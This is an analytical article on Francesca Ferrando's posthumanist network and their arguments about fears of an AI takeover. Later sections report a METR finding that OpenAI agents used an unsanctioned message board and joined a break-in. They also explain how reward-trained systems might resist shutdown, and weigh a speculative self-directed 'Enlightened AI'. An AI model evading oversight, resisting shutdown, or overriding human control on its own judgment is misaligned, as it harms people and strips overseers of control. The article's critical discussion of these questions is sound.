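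Plain language also has a drawback, as the university's report shows. One of its headings is "Human being + technology = Posthumanism", and the writer explains that posthumanism regards humans as "enhanced beings". That is close to transhumanism, which Ferrando had set out to distinguish from their own view. The mistake may be the reporter's or the translator's. But Manzocco blurred the same distinction after reading a whole book by Ferrando, and an audience can learn much less from an hour online.

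### The Global Posthuman Network

Ferrando has put at least as much effort into building a community as into talking to the public. In *Projects & Community Building* they describe themselves as the founding member of the Global Posthuman Network, an online platform for several projects. The New York Posthuman Research Group dates from 2014, and its board consists of Ferrando, Kevin LaGrandeur, Farzad Mahootian, Jim McBride and Yunus Tuncel. Mahootian also taught in Liberal Studies and was Ferrando's teaching advisor. The network also supports a World Society of Posthuman Studies and the Posthuman Global Symposiums, a conference series at NYU. These ties have lasted, and the Global Posthuman Network listed Ferrando, LaGrandeur and Tuncel among the five speakers for an online panel on posthumanism that Yeditepe University in Istanbul planned for June 2026.

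The Global Posthuman Network's newsletter had about 1,400 members in 2024, according to its sign-up page, *SUBSCRIBE!*. That is respectable for a specialized field in the humanities, though very small compared with YouTube audiences. The newsletter invites readers to start regional groups, and this has worked in India. In *Posthuman Renaissance(s)*, the Indian Posthuman Network names Ferrando as a founder-member and introduces newcomers to posthumanism through seven definitions it attributes to Ferrando.

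Teaching has become a larger part of the work. The Posthuman Academy, a related venture, ran an online course called "Posthuman Educator" for people who wanted to bring these ideas into education. It lasted several months and included group sessions, laboratories, discussion circles and a project by each participant. In its January newsletter, *POSTHUMAN NEWS* (2026), the network announced a closing ceremony for 21 February 2026. Participants were to receive a certificate of participation, an entry in an online database of posthuman educators and an invitation to apply for internships. The announcement mentions no examination, so an employer should treat the certificate as evidence of attendance and commitment.

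The network's gatherings have changed along with Ferrando's philosophy. According to *POSTHUMAN NEWS* (2024), members met in the summer of 2024 at the World Congress of Philosophy in Rome, an ordinary academic setting, and at a Posthuman Summer Camp in Galliera. In May 2025 the Puebla campus of Tec de Monterrey hosted the first colloquium on existential posthumanism. On the recording page, *International Colloquium on Existential Posthumanism Re-Embracing Our Vital Sense*, the organizers say that posthumanism needs to become a "Philosophy of Life", and they promise debates and activities at local places of interest.

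In late 2025 Ferrando returned to Turin for a Winter Posthuman School organized in part by CIRSDe, their former employer. Ferrando and Roberto Marchesini, a philosopher who writes on humans and other animals, opened the school with a public lecture. The Global Posthuman Network, also an organizer, reports that participants from across Italy filled all 50 places and walked in silence along the Dora River between lectures and workshops.

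The second colloquium on existential posthumanism took place at Presidency University in Kolkata from 14 to 16 January 2026. The university's English department and the Indian network hosted it with the Global Posthuman Network, which counted more than 70 participants. The programme, *Second World Colloquium on Existential Posthumanism*, lists plenaries by Ferrando and the philosopher Debashish Banerji. The theme was "Posthuman Renaissance(s)", and participants walked to places associated with the Bengal Renaissance, a movement of reform and learning that began in Kolkata in the nineteenth century. The walk was good teaching because Ferrando's books present humanism as mostly a European story, and the Bengal Renaissance had its own idea of what a human being could become. Ferrando's other engagements in 2026 included talks on AI in Singapore and Izmir.

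In *(In)Forming Coexistence*, Università Iuav di Venezia announced the third colloquium for 14 to 16 October 2026, with Ferrando and Marchesini as keynote speakers. The organizers planned an in-person event in English and Italian, with five- to eight-minute talks, workshops, posters and performances. Presenters were to pay €150 and listeners €50, though the university's students could listen for free. One strand was about how practices of war could become practices of coexistence, with war treated as a "dis/ease". The university's pages were published before the colloquium, so they do not show whether it went ahead or how many people attended.

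## What does Ferrando say about AI and the fear that it will take over?

Ferrando's survey at Reading was about how students pictured robots. In essays and talks after the doctorate, Ferrando discussed the fear that AI will take control of the world from humans. Ferrando thinks this fear is misdirected, and first said so in an essay about religion.

### Robots and prophets

*The Posthuman Divine: When Robots Can Be Enlightened* (Ferrando, 2020) introduces a special issue of the journal *Sophia* on the future of religion. Ferrando argues that people picture the divine in terms of their own society. The examples range from the female figurines of the Stone Age, through the Babylonian epic in which the god Marduk kills the mother goddess Tiamat and makes the world from her carcass, to the male prophets of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Ferrando expects the picture to change again if humans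 come to live alongside sentient robots. Existing religions may struggle with this, because most give humans privileges that they deny to other beings. Ferrando asks, for example, whether a Christian church could baptize a robot if paradise is open only to humans.

Ferrando brings up the fear of an AI takeover in a passage about Google, after writing that people used to say "only God knows" and now say "let me Google it". Ferrando mentions that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that AI could take over, and replies that "AI has already taken over". The only reason Ferrando gives is that most people in post-industrial societies spend more time with screens than with other people.

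This doesn't answer Bostrom's worry that a machine intelligence could outwit people and take decisions out of their hands. Someone who spends every evening watching films may be wasting their life, but they can still turn off the television, whereas they might not be able to turn off such a machine.

Ferrando also writes that "some could point out" that Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017, is on some level already enlightened, because most of its answers in public debates concern justice for many species. Ferrando wisely doesn't endorse this, since a robot can give such answers simply because its makers supplied them. The essay is more convincing when Ferrando points out that people rarely discuss the mining behind an iPhone, or the waste that results when a company makes new models incompatible with old ones.

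### The 2022 essay, step by step

Ferrando expanded the remark about a takeover into a full argument in "Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence? A Posthumanist Take on the AI Takeover Scenario", a chapter in *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Grunert, Craglia and colleagues (2022). The book came out of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It contains 45 short essays by artists, historians, sociologists and scientists, according to *E-book* (2022) by Baltan Laboratories, the Eindhoven organization that supported the book.

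As in the talk at Tec de Monterrey, Ferrando starts from people's dependence on machines, adding that the commercial food chain relies heavily on AI. Ferrando's example of what can go wrong is the May 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. People also depend on technology for their sense of themselves. They reach for a phone to photograph a rare butterfly, which may be gone by then. Meanwhile, data brokers trade people's information, usually without their consent. Ferrando says that in this sense AI has already taken over. Ferrando calls this a "wake-up call" and adds that recognizing it doesn't mean accepting how companies now build AI.

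"Taken over" here means "become indispensable", which electricity did long ago. And human criminals carried out the pipeline attack, so it shows how much Americans depend on computers but little about AI. But people who fear a takeover could use Ferrando's evidence as one more reason to worry, because the more a country's food supply relies on a system, the harder it is to switch that system off when it goes wrong.

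Ferrando next asks who "we" are in the story of humans against machines. In that story, "we" may lose the "ontological crown", meaning dominion over the planet. But racism and sexism have kept many people from ever sharing in that dominion, so they can't lose it. For Ferrando, human/machine is one more of the ranked pairs that post-dualism rejects, and repeating it without thinking helps keep alive a habit long used to justify ruling over others.

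This is a fair historical challenge, because people who write about "humanity's" control of the planet seldom say which humans have it. But it is no reason to worry less about the future. A woman without a vote in 1900 had no share in that control, but she had a life, a family and some freedom, and a hostile machine could have taken all of those from her. In the worst takeover scenarios everybody dies, including people who never had any power.

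Ferrando then argues that fear can bring about what people fear, and uses Elon Musk as the example. Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers, has said that AI could come to treat humans like house pets unless such a connection exists. Ferrando takes him to mean that humans can beat the machines only by becoming machines, and objects to the moral command behind this, "become technology, or die out".

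Ferrando objects to the motive for brain implants rather than to the implants themselves. Ferrando accepts that they may do good, citing deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and for depression that other treatments have not relieved, and agrees with Musk that a regulator is "certainly needed at this stage". But Ferrando worries about frightened people accepting implants from private companies and handing over data on their brain activity. Ferrando recalls the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which Facebook data was used for psychological targeting, and calls trusting companies with neural data "a serious leap of faith".

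Ferrando's example is a good warning about privacy, but it isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a bank run, depositors who fear that the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In Ferrando's example, people who fear that AI will rule them end up under surveillance by a company, which is a different harm. Fear can also prevent the feared outcome by leading people to take precautions. The encyclopedia entry that Ferrando cites on this point is titled "Prophecy, Self-Fulfilling/Self-Defeating", but Ferrando discusses only the self-fulfilling kind.

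The essay's main claim is that the enemy "may not be AI, but the human intentions behind the development of AI". Ferrando supports it with existing harms, including racist and sexist bias in algorithms, toxic electronic waste and satellite debris in orbit. People made the choices that led to each of these harms, and different choices would have done less damage.

With the word "may" in that sentence, Ferrando only suggests that the real source of danger lies in human intentions. The Moscow journal *Chelovek* published a translation by N. B. Afanasov, *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта* (2025), with a new abstract in Russian and English. According to the abstract, the author "shows" this, so the essay is a better source for Ferrando's view.

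### Is technology already aware?

Ferrando ends the 2022 essay by claiming that we need not wait for superintelligent AI for technology to be aware, because "awareness is the mark of existence; in this sense, technology is already aware".

Ferrando reasons that whatever exists is aware, technology exists, and so technology is aware. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the same reasoning would prove that a teaspoon is aware, and Ferrando gives no argument for the first premise. Some philosophers do defend a similar view, called panpsychism, which holds that mind is present in all matter, but they find it hard to explain how. The premise may come partly from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy that Ferrando cites in the essay on robots and religion. Advaita holds that awareness persists through waking, dreaming and deep sleep.

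Even a reader who accepts the premise learns nothing about AI from it. People who ask whether a chatbot is aware usually want to know whether it can suffer, or whether being one feels like anything, and they expect a different answer for a teaspoon. The premise is also irrelevant to the fear of a takeover, since a system can do a great deal of harm without being aware of anything.

Ferrando ended by writing that technology need not wait for superintelligent AI in order to be aware. In the Russian version, this became the milder claim that people should not wait for such an AI in order to realize what technology is. The new claim is more sensible, but it isn't Ferrando's, and the next sentence still describes technology as already aware.

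### When a system does what nobody intended

Researchers who fear a loss of control would say that Ferrando leaves out the case they worry about most, in which a system acts against its builders' intentions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticize this position, describe it as a concern that power-seeking AI could act on its own and seize critical infrastructure, or even humanity as a whole. A system could act this way without malice. Engineers train it by rewarding results, and it may learn to get those results in ways they never wanted. It will also usually do better at its task if nobody switches it off, so it may resist being switched off.

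The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that hundreds of them had joined a break-in at another company. This could have happened even if nobody had feared these agents or made films about them.

Ferrando could reply that people chose the agents' goals, gave them their tools and set the conditions of the test. On this view, the agents' conduct reflects the company that made them, as biased algorithms reflect the society that produced them. This reply is a reconstruction, and Ferrando has not made it about these agents. In their own writing, Ferrando comes closest to it in the text of the 2026 Singapore talk, where they ask whether we are willing to take responsibility "for the ways we train AI".

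The reply is right about who should answer for the damage, but it doesn't show that anybody could have stopped the agents in time, which is what the researchers want to know. "Intentions" is also too narrow a word, because a company can build a dangerous system through haste or ignorance while intending only to make a useful product. Ferrando's claim becomes more plausible if it covers everything people do and neglect to do when they build AI. But then it no longer conflicts with the fear of losing control, because people can be at fault for not knowing what a system will do.

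### Who "we" are, and what frightening stories do

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli (2025) approaches Ferrando's question about "we" from the opposite side. Some philosophers say that AI may kill us all or ruin our hopes for the future, and he asks what "our" means there and why it could not include superintelligent AIs. The answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. If you are essentially an animal of a certain species, no AI can be one of us. If you are essentially a mind, and a computer could run one, then perhaps an AI can be one of us, and a future full of flourishing AIs might not be the end of "us" even if every human had died.

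Ferrando points out that the word "we" has excluded some humans, and Sauchelli asks whether it should include machines. Anyone who rejects the division between human and machine, as Ferrando does, should take that question seriously. But Ferrando has also criticized scholars who welcome robots while ignoring feminism and race. It would be strange for Ferrando's philosophy to lead to a "we" that included superintelligent machines before it properly included all humans.

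Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans. The reviewers trace this habit to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, and argue that it casts humans and machines as rivals. They found that few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their review is better evidence for Ferrando's complaint about "us" against "the machines" than anything in the 2022 essay, which refers to the mainstream media in general and gives no count.

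The same review gives examples of how the stories affect policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco about "the risk of extinction from AI". The center also helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, which would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Critics told lawmakers, in effect, that they were focusing on speculative threats while companies built monopolies and police forces used AI against vulnerable groups. Bareis and colleagues largely agree, and want attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is built into society now.

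So Ferrando is right that stories about AI have consequences. But in California they led to a proposal for the kind of oversight Ferrando calls necessary, not to AI becoming the enemy people feared. The review's search ended almost two years before METR's report on OpenAI's agents, so its conclusion that the literature on uncontrollable AI is speculative applies to papers written without that evidence.

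The reviewers object to papers that define dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness or moral feeling, because nobody can observe these from outside. The same objection applies to Ferrando's claim that technology is already aware.

### Singapore and Izmir

On 4 March 2026 Ferrando gave the opening keynote at a symposium on AI and arts education at LASALLE College of the Arts in Singapore. The programme, LASALLE's *Posthuman Pedagogies* (2026), listed it as "The Art of Being Posthuman", with short exercises and a live dialogue with generative AI. Ferrando's text in the proceedings, *Posthuman Pedagogies* by Ferrando, Prawesti and colleagues (2026), is called "The AI Mirror". Ferrando says in an acknowledgment that the text "emerged in dialogue with generative AI" and that responsibility for the ideas remains human. The text includes several answers from ChatGPT, which are not Ferrando's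 words.

Ferrando asked the audience whether current AI systems are aware, and then whether they are *not* aware, so that people on both sides would notice their assumptions. This is more careful than the ending of the 2022 essay because it leaves the question open. Ferrando then asked ChatGPT whether it understood what it generated, and whether it understood Ferrando. It answered "No" both times, and Ferrando calls it "honest as a child". But companies train their chatbots in how to talk about themselves, so ChatGPT's "no" is evidence as weak as a "yes" would have been.

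They also discussed lethal drones. ChatGPT's answer was that the people who design, deploy and command such systems remain fully accountable, and Ferrando adds that responsibility stays "visible, traceable, and all too human". "Traceable" is optimistic, because when a drone kills the wrong person, the designer and the commander can blame each other, and naming both doesn't settle how much of the blame each bears.

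In the talk, Ferrando wonders whether an AI that understood consequences could become a conscientious objector, and whether one that learned it had caused harm might carry something like intergenerational trauma. Ferrando then imagines "Enlightened AI", an advanced system that chooses, through its own internal processes, to act for the good of the whole and not just for humans or for profit. Ferrando says the idea is meant to widen the range of stories people tell and is not a prediction.

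The story is less comforting than Ferrando intends. A machine that decides for itself what is good for the whole web of life is already outside human control, and it differs from the frightening version only in its good intentions. Ferrando holds that humans are causing a mass extinction, and an AI that agreed and cared about every species might conclude that it should put strict limits on humans. Ferrando also doesn't explain how anyone could tell an enlightened AI from one that had only learned to sound enlightened, which was already the difficulty with Sophia.

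Ferrando suggests that it may be a mistake to ask whether humans control AI or AI controls humans. A person writes a prompt, the system's answer affects what the person thinks, and the next prompt reflects that. This is a good description of a student working with a chatbot, and it was useful for an audience of art teachers. It fits less well when an agent works for hours without a human reading its output.

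After the symposium, the Global Posthuman Network wrote in its newsletter that "AI is not a threat, but an invitation". The network was summarizing an insight from the whole event, not quoting Ferrando, whose text deals with drones and biased data as well as creativity.

In May the Global Posthuman Network announced Ferrando as a keynote speaker at a symposium on AI and cultural production at Ege University in Izmir, from 6 to 8 May 2026. It also named Aarthi Vadde, Kevin LaGrandeur, Stefan Lorenz Sorgner and Sümeyra Buran as keynote speakers. The organizers wanted to discuss how AI-generated literature, music and art affect ideas of authorship and creativity. As in Singapore, the audience came from the arts and humanities, not from AI laboratories or government.

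### Pauses, laws and alignment research

Ferrando has one formal tie to people who work on existential risk, a seat on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation. The foundation's biography of Ferrando covers their teaching, degrees and books and mentions no work on AI policy. Its blog also carried the opening of the essay on robots and religion, under the title *The Posthuman Divine*. Neither page shows that Ferrando shares the foundation's views about AI or has advised it on the subject.

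In the 2022 essay, Ferrando gives their view on laws in one sentence, which supports a regulator. They don't say what powers it should have or whether it should be national or international. Max Craglia and Emilia Gómez's introduction to the same book describes the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorted uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and set requirements for each level. Ferrando discusses only Musk's call for a regulator.

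In the two essays and the Singapore text, Ferrando takes no position on pausing AI development or on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Ferrando comes closest in the Singapore text, asking whether awareness might be a more urgent task than control and writing that the age of AI is "not a problem to be solved". Ferrando doesn't mention alignment research, and a person can want both awareness and control, so it would be wrong to count Ferrando among its opponents, though an alignment researcher could read these remarks as a rejection of their work.
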